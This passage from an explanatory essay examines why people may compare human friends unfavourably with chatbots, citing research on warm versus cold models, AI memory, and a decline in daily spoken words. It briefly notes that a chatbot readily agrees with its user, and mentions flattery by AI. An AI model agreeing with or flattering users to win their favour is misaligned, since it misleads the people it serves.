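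Unlike rats, people can also think about the comparison. In the experiments on faces, instructions about what belonged together changed how much contrast people showed. If the woman reminds herself that the chatbot loses nothing by agreeing, she may stop comparing her friend to it.

These differences might shrink as the technology improves, because people could come to put an AI with a memory and a voice in the same category as friends. So far, the evidence that memory matters is weak. Kirk's participants clearly noticed it, but it did little to make them see the AI as a friend. Warm models seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones even without memory, which may be why adding memory made so little difference. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory to matter more in future systems that remember everything and can read a user's emails and documents. They argue that such an AI could make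 people feel understood with almost no effort, even without flattering them.

Friendships may also be growing more like chatbot conversations. The Association for Psychological Science reports on psychologist Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried audio recorders. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total drop of 28%. Pfeifer suspects that typed messages have replaced some of this speech. The woman is more likely to compare a friend with a chatbot if they mostly text than if the friend comes round for supper.
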